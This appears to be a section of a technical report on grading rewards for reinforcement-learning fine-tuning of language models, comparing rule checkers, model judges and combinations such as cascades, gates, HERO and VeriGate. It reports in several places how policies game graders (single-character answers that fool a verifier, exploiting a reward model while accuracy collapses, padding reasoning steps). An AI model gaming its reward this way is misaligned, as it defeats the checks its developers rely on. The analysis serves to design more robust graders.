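Xu and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models with their rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, and then with the same checker backed by TinyV.

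| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | With TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Olympiad | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Average | 51.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 60.0 |

The average gains of 2.6 and 2.8 points are worth 6% more time per step, but most of the gain comes from HardVerify-Math, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues built from questions whose correct answers Prime Verifier tends to reject. Without that benchmark, the average gains are 0.2 and 1.6 points. The 4.8-point gain on AMC is a difference of four questions.

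The training data also favoured TinyV, because Xu and colleagues chose 5,000 questions on which the rules had already rejected correct answers. A typical dataset would have fewer such errors to correct. However, they graded the three ordinary benchmarks with Prime Verifier, which may have hidden some of the benefit by rejecting correct answers in unusual forms.

xVerify seems to have a much larger advantage over rules. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter version judged 97.5% of answers correctly and Math-Verify only 65.9%. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify improved on Math-Verify by just 0.8 points when each served as the reward.

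One reason is that the 65.9% includes question types that Math-Verify can't handle, such as classification. On mathematics alone, the figures are 96.4% and 86.7%. As Gupta and Joshi note, the policy also learned to box its answers. Many of the formatting failures that count against Math-Verify in a test on fixed answers would therefore have disappeared in training even without a judge.

### Gains outside mathematics

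Results from other subjects vary more. Aggarwal and colleagues nearly doubled the score by replacing rules with a language model in an experiment on answers such as matrices and piecewise functions. Yu and colleagues compared graders across seven benchmarks and found that a trained model grader did slightly worse than rules. The model grader helped most where the rules rejected a large share of correct answers. Customer stories from companies that sell RFT can add to this evidence only if they name the grader and include a run with a cheaper one.

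For open-ended answers, there is often no rule-based run to compare with, so the question is how much the policy improves over its untrained version. Yazdani and colleagues trained three policies on medical prompts with automatically generated rubrics, then tested them on new prompts of the same kind and on HealthBench. These are the percentages of criteria that the policies met before and after ordinary GRPO training:

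| Policy | Same kind of prompts | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.1 → 67.7 | 58.8 → 59.8 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 37.2 → 53.8 | 42.7 → 44.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.1 → 48.3 | 39.8 → 39.9 |

Llama gained 17 points on the first test and almost nothing on the second. It may have learned what this set of rubrics rewards without becoming much better at answering medical questions in general. A team deciding whether the judge was worth the money should therefore measure the gain with criteria from a different source.

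### Paying for fewer verdicts

In rubric training, many verdicts don't affect how a weighted score ranks the rollouts in a group, because every rollout gets the same verdict. Yazdani and colleagues found this for 52% to 81% of criteria.

Their method tries to predict which criteria will separate the answers. A small network reads each criterion and estimates its difficulty, b, and how sharply it distinguishes good answers from poor ones, a. If z is the quality of an answer, then:

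chance of meeting the criterion = Φ(a × (z − b))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. When quality equals difficulty, the chance is 50% and the verdict is most informative. When a is 1 and quality is two units above difficulty, the chance is 98% and the verdict carries about a fifth as much information. After each criterion, the code updates its estimates of the answers' quality and picks the next most informative criterion.

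Averaged over four datasets, this method with half the criteria scored within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with all of them. Using a random half of the criteria lowered ordinary GRPO's score by 2.3 points. The new method scored about a point higher when it used every criterion. Each condition had only one training run, so differences this small are uncertain.

### A break-even test

Before paying for a model grader, a team can estimate how much it could gain from one. Suppose a deterministic grader accepts 350 of 1,000 sampled answers, all of them good, and rejects 650. An expert checks 200 of the rejected answers and finds that 40 are good. That suggests about 130 of the 650 are good, so the grader rejects about 130 of 480 good answers, or 27%.

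Next, someone sorts the 40 by cause. Suppose 25 failed because of units, punctuation or other differences that code can handle, so better rules would recover about 81 of the 130. Suppose also that a judge rechecks the remaining rejections, recovering 80% of the good answers and wrongly accepting 3% of the bad ones. The last column uses J/σ, the measure of learning speed from the section on grader errors.

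| Grader | Good answers accepted | Bad answers accepted | J | Learning speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present rules | 350 of 480 | 0 of 520 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Better rules | 431 of 480 | 0 of 520 | 0.90 | 1.19 |
| Better rules and a judge | 470 of 480 | 16 of 520 | 0.95 | 1.24 |

Better rules speed up learning by 19%, and the judge adds less than 5% to that. If the errors are random, the team could get about the same benefit by training 5% longer, so the judge is worth using only if it adds less than 5% to the cost of the run. In the 40,000-answer example, the judge would recheck about 22,800 answers, which would cost $17 with the small judge or $341 with the large one. The small judge breaks even if the rest of the run costs about $370, and the large one if it costs about $7,400.

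The judge is worth more than this if the rejected answers all come from one kind of question, because longer training wouldn't fix that. It is worth less if the 16 bad answers share a feature that the policy can learn to produce. If the code also accepts bad answers, as a label check does when the explanation is invented, the expert needs to sample the accepted answers too.

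## Combining deterministic and model graders

Using code and a model grader together can give a better reward than either gives alone, but only if they are combined in a way that suits the code's errors. The model grader should recheck rejected answers if the code rejects too many good ones, and accepted answers if the code accepts too many bad ones. In one experiment on mathematics, adding the two scores did barely better than code alone.

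### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | How it works | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | an answer must pass the code before the judge scores it | the code checks only part of what matters |
| Cascade | the judge rechecks only what the code rejected | the code rejects many good answers |
| Weighted sum | the reward is an average of both scores | each part is useful even if the other fails |
| Within-group ranking | the judge ranks accepted answers against each other, and rejected ones against each other | the code is reliable but often gives every rollout the same score |

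TinyV, described in the previous section, is the judge in a cascade. Gates and cascades also save money because the judge grades only some of the answers.

### Error rates of a cascade and a gate

Let R be the code's recall and F its false-positive rate. Let a and b be the shares of good and bad answers that the judge accepts, among those it receives. In a cascade, an answer earns a reward if either grader accepts it:

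recall = R + (1 − R) × a
false-positive rate = F + (1 − F) × b

Suppose a rule checker has 86% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and a model judge rechecks the answers the checker rejects, accepting 80% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Recall rises to 0.86 + 0.14 × 0.8, or 97.2%, but the false-positive rate rises to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1, or 10.9%. J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate, therefore rises only from 0.85 to 0.863. If the judge accepts just 2% of the bad answers, J reaches 0.94.

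With these rules, the judge improves J only if it accepts fewer than 11.3% of the bad answers. Even 80% recall is optimistic for a small judge, since the two that Huang and colleagues used in this role had recall of 49% and 62%.

On hard prompts, a small gain in J can come with a large increase in the share of rewarded answers that are bad. If 125 of 1,000 rollouts are good, the rules alone accept about 108 good answers and 9 bad ones. With the 10% judge, the cascade accepts about 122 good answers and 95 bad ones, so 44% of the rewarded answers are bad.

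A gate makes the opposite trade. Both graders have to accept the answer, so the rates multiply:

recall = R × a
false-positive rate = F × b

The table shows both arrangements for the rule checker and for a label check like the one in the Copernicus example. The label check's assumed acceptance rates are 99% for good rollouts and 40% for bad ones. The rate for bad rollouts is that high because the check ignores the explanation.

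| Code | Arrangement | Good accepted | Bad accepted | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | code alone | 86% | 1% | 0.85 |
| Rule checker | cascade | 97.2% | 10.9% | 0.86 |
| Rule checker | gate | 68.8% | 0.1% | 0.69 |
| Label check | code alone | 99% | 40% | 0.59 |
| Label check | cascade | 99.8% | 46% | 0.54 |
| Label check | gate | 79.2% | 4% | 0.75 |

Adding the same judge improves the rule checker only in a cascade and the label check only in a gate. For the label check, the gate also scores higher than the judge alone, which would have a J of 0.70.

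The team should measure the judge's error rates on the answers it will receive. If a label check runs first, every bad answer that reaches the judge has the right label, so the judge has to detect the invented detail in the explanation. Its false-positive rate on these answers may be much higher than on a mixture that includes obvious mistakes.

A gate is also harder to exploit than a cascade because the code rejects an empty answer even if the judge would accept it. In a cascade, the judge rechecks answers that the code rejected, so an empty answer can still earn a reward. In Huang and colleagues' cascade, the policy learned to exploit the fine-tuned verifier by answering with single characters. A few lines of code that reject empty and meaningless answers before the judge's recheck would block the simplest of these tricks.

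### How style can pay for a wrong answer

A weighted sum lets a high score on one part make up for failure on another. In OpenAI's example of extracting a name and an email address, the reward is the average of the two scores, so a record with the wrong address can still get 0.5.

The next table compares three formulas for combining a code check with a judge's style score. The sum is 0.4 × code + 0.6 × judge, and the cap is the smaller of that sum and the code score.

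| Answer | Code | Judge | Sum | Product | Cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right but terse | 1 | 0.2 | 0.52 | 0.20 | 0.52 |
| Right but badly written | 1 | 0.0 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Wrong but polished | 0 | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wrong and clumsy | 0 | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Under the sum, the polished wrong answer scores higher than both right ones. The product and the cap both give wrong answers 0, but the product also gives 0 to the badly written right answer. The cap scores every right answer above every wrong one. OpenAI's multigrader can express either formula, since it supports multiplication, min and max.

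Giving the code grader more weight than the model judge keeps right answers ahead of wrong ones, but training can still reinforce wrong answers. If all eight rollouts for a prompt are wrong, their code scores are equal and the judge's scores alone determine the advantages. A polished wrong answer can then get as large a boost as the only correct answer in another group would.

*Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (2026) describes this problem in a system whose judge gave partial credit to broken output. With a judge weight of 0.5, a broken output had a positive advantage whenever its judge score was more than twice the group's average reward. The paper recommends setting the judge's score to 0 when the code check fails, or using the judge only to break ties among answers that pass. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), on training a model to play chess,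 uses a gate for a related reason. When the reward is a sum, a policy can raise it by mastering the easy part without improving on the hard part.

Adding the scores is reasonable when each part has value on its own, as with ten unrelated fields from a contract. Even then, the part whose scores vary most has the most influence on the advantages. *GDPO* (2026) addresses this by normalising each reward separately within the group before combining them. In five runs on tool calling, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored higher on both correctness and format with this method than with ordinary GRPO. But code computed both rewards, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when one comes from a noisy judge. Separate normalisation could make the noise worse, because it magnifies small differences in the judge's scores.

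### A combined grader for the refund agent

The refund task from the section on Python graders suits a gate, because code can check the refund but not the final message. A combined grader could look like this:

```
grade(rollout, task):
    if rollout calls a forbidden tool:
        return 0

    database = fresh copy of task.starting_database
    replay rollout.tool_calls on database
    if database does not match task.target_database:
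        return 0

    message = judge(rollout.final_message, changes in database)
    return 0.4 + 0.6 × message
```

The judge has three levels to choose from:

```
1.0  States the refund correctly and promises nothing else.
0.5  Says nothing false, but leaves out the amount or the item.
0.0  Says or implies anything that the database changes contradict.
```

The judge receives the list of database changes so that it can compare the message with what happened, instead of relying on the agent's own account. Here are three rollouts:

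1. The first refunds $40 and says so.
2. The second refunds $40 but tells the customer, "you'll get everything back".
3. The third refunds $100 and politely reports a refund of $100.

| Rollout | State check | Message | Gate | Advantage | Weighted sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 1.0 | 1.0 | +1.30 | 1.0 | +1.34 |
| 2 | pass | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.16 | 0.4 | −1.07 |
| 3 | fail | 1.0 (sum only) | 0.0 | −1.14 | 0.6 | −0.27 |

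The weighted sum uses the same weights, 0.4 for the state and 0.6 for the message. It ranks the overpayment above the rollout with the correct refund but a misleading message. With the gate, the third rollout, the overpayment, never reaches the judge and gets the lowest score.

Giving the second rollout 0.4 carries the usual risk of partial credit. If every other rollout in the group fails the state check, training strongly reinforces the misleading message. A firm that can't accept such messages should score them 0.

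A gate's main drawback is that it provides no signal when every rollout fails. If the agent rarely gets the refund right, training should start with easier tasks or some supervised fine-tuning. The next two arrangements instead use a model to rank failed answers.

### Ranking answers that got the same verdict

Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, combined a rule checker with a reward model in a method called HERO. The checker sorts the rollouts for a prompt into accepted and rejected. The reward model then scores them, and each rollout gets a position between 0 (the lowest score among rollouts with the same verdict) and 1 (the highest):

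rejected: reward = −α + 2α × position
accepted: reward = 1 − α + 2α × position

When α is 0.05, rejected answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05, and accepted ones get rewards between 0.95 and 1.05, so the reward model can't move a rejected answer above an accepted one. In a group with three accepted answers and five rejected ones, with rewards evenly spaced across each range, the accepted answers have advantages from +1.18 to +1.39 instead of +1.29 each. The rejected ones range from −0.88 to −0.67 instead of −0.77 each.

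If the code rejects all eight answers, however, the policy trains on the reward model alone, and the small α does not limit the reward model's influence under the usual GRPO formula. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels α, so eight answers with evenly spaced scores get advantages from −1.53 to +1.53 whatever its value.

Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 mathematics problems at a time. In the table, the first number in each cell is the average on four benchmarks that code can grade, and the second is the average on two that GPT-4o graded. Before this training, the model averaged 48.2 on the first four and 47.1 on the other two.

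| Grader | Easy-to-check problems | Hard-to-check problems | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 58.3 / 57.1 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.1 / 58.9 |
| Reward model | 56.4 / 54.6 | 55.1 / 53.7 | 55.1 / 54.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as judge | 58.1 / 62.5 | 55.6 / 54.5 | 58.0 / 63.3 |
| HERO | 62.0 / 66.3 | 56.8 / 56.5 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

HERO has the best score in every column. It beats the rules by up to 9.4 points, but it beats an ordinary prompted judge by 0.8 to 3.9 points. The comparison with the prompted judge appears only in an appendix. Any competent model grader may therefore provide much of the improvement over rules. The "hard-to-check" problems are also ones on which a generated answer had failed the checker, so some may just be hard to solve.

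Models trained on weighted sums of the same two scores did much worse than those trained with HERO. When the training problems were easy to check, models trained with three weightings scored 55.9 to 58.7 on the first four benchmarks and 60.2 to 61.4 on HardVerify-Math, one of the two benchmarks that GPT-4o graded. Training with rules alone gave 58.3 and 61.0, and HERO gave 62.0 and 73.2.

Most of the benefit seems to come from ranking the rejected answers. On HardVerify-Math, the model scored 62.2 with no ranking, 65.2 when the reward model ranked only accepted answers, and 68.4 when it ranked only rejected ones. Some rejected answers are correct but in an unusual format, and ranking also provides a signal when every answer in the group fails.

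HERO also uses a larger reward multiplier on prompts where the reward model's scores vary more. The usual GRPO formula would cancel this multiplier, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Yet removing the multiplier lowered the HardVerify-Math score from 73.2 to 69.4. Either the training software skips the division, or differences of about four points can arise by chance on this test of 250 problems.

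Tao and colleagues tested HERO only on mathematics, with a checker that rarely accepts a wrong answer, and their own results give a reason for caution elsewhere. When they trained on hard-to-check problems with the reward model alone, the average score it gave rose from below 5 to above 30 in 100 steps, while the policy's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from about 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100. HERO relies on the same reward model whenever the checker rejects every answer in a group, so a policy that mostly fails could learn to exploit it.

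### Consulting a model only when every rollout fails

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) limits the use of the model grader further. If the code accepts at least one rollout for a prompt, training uses only the code's verdicts. If it rejects all of them, a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. Before training, all eight rollouts failed on 45.6% of MATH training prompts for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and on 41.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model.

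For each step, VeriGate adds up the scores from that step to the end of the answer, then compares these totals across the group. A step therefore gets credit for leading to good later steps. The table shows the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the published results.

| Training reward | Average |
|---|---|
| Code only, GRPO | 24.8 |
| Code only, without dividing by the standard deviation (Dr. GRPO) | 26.6 |
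| Process reward model only, one score per answer | 10.0 |
| The same, but only when every rollout fails | 26.7 |
| Process reward model only, scores per step | 21.7 |
| The same, but only when every rollout fails (VeriGate) | 27.8 |

Using the process reward model only on groups in which every attempt failed made a large difference with either kind of score. Agrawal and colleagues also tried adding the code grader's result to the step scores on every prompt, with several weights, but found no consistent improvement.

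The gain over code alone is smaller. The VeriGate paper reports average accuracy improvements of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one, but these figures average the relative gains on each benchmark, so the larger model's rise from two to three correct answers out of 30 on AIME counts as a 50% gain. In percentage points, the average improvement over GRPO is 3.0 for the smaller model and 1.6 for the larger. On the smaller model, Dr. GRPO, which needs no model grader, achieved more than half of VeriGate's gain.

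A policy may also be able to exploit the step totals by adding steps. If step scores are never negative, an answer with eight mediocre steps starts with twice the total of an answer with four equally mediocre steps. Agrawal and colleagues prove that a trick gains nothing if it changes all the totals in a group in the same way, but their proof doesn't cover a single rollout that adds steps.

The VeriGate paper reports tests only on mathematics and says that code generation, tool use and long tasks need further work. VeriGate also does not address the deterministic grader's errors in groups where that grader accepts some rollouts and rejects others.

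### Estimating the error rate instead of rechecking every answer

A judge can also help without grading every rejected answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) proposes two ways to correct training for a grader's known error rates. One needs only the false-negative rate, which Gupta and Joshi describe estimating during training by sending about 10% of the rule checker's rejections to a small verifier.

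The calculation is the same as the previous section's break-even test, with the verifier in place of the expert. It needs a tenth of the calls a cascade would, and the training code can use the estimate to adjust its updates.

In an experiment where the rules rejected good answers because of their format, the corrected run scored 31.2, compared with 20.4 for the uncorrected one. With real graders, Gupta and Joshi report smaller gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule reward.

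The other correction needs both error rates. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, applied it to reward models whose scores they had turned into yes-or-no verdicts:

corrected reward = (reward − false-positive rate) / J

AceMath-7B-RM, one of these reward models, had an estimated false-positive rate of 2.0% and a false-negative rate of 39.2%, so J is 0.588. An accepted answer gets a reward of 0.98/0.588, or 1.67, and a rejected one gets −0.02/0.588, or −0.03. The average reward is therefore exactly 1 for correct answers and 0 for incorrect ones.

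GRPO's division by the standard deviation would cancel this correction, so El Mansouri and colleagues used two versions. The first leaves out the division, and the second divides by an estimate of what the standard deviation would be without grader errors. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the first version raised the accuracy of two small policies by 2.3 to 6.7 points. On programming problems, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

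The first version may work by scaling up the advantages rather than by removing errors. With one pair of error rates for all prompts, the correction just multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which is 1.7 for AceMath. This gives the reward more influence relative to the penalty for drifting from the original model. In a test with artificial errors, Llama-3.2-1B scored 71.0 with the correction and only 65.7 when it trained on error-free rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction may act as regularisation, but larger updates could also explain why it beat a perfect grader. Weakening the penalty needs no labels, so it is worth trying first.

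The error rates can be far off. El Mansouri and colleagues estimated them on about 1,500 problems, using wrong answers they created by changing numbers in correct ones. When Tao and colleagues tested the same AceMath model on three language models' answers to difficult problems, it accepted 18% to 46% of the wrong ones, depending on the pass mark.

Both corrections assume that the grader's errors depend only on whether an answer is good or bad. Gupta and Joshi report that the first failed when wrong reference answers matched the policy's own mistakes, even with the true error rates. Nobody has tested either correction against a false positive that the policy can learn to trigger.
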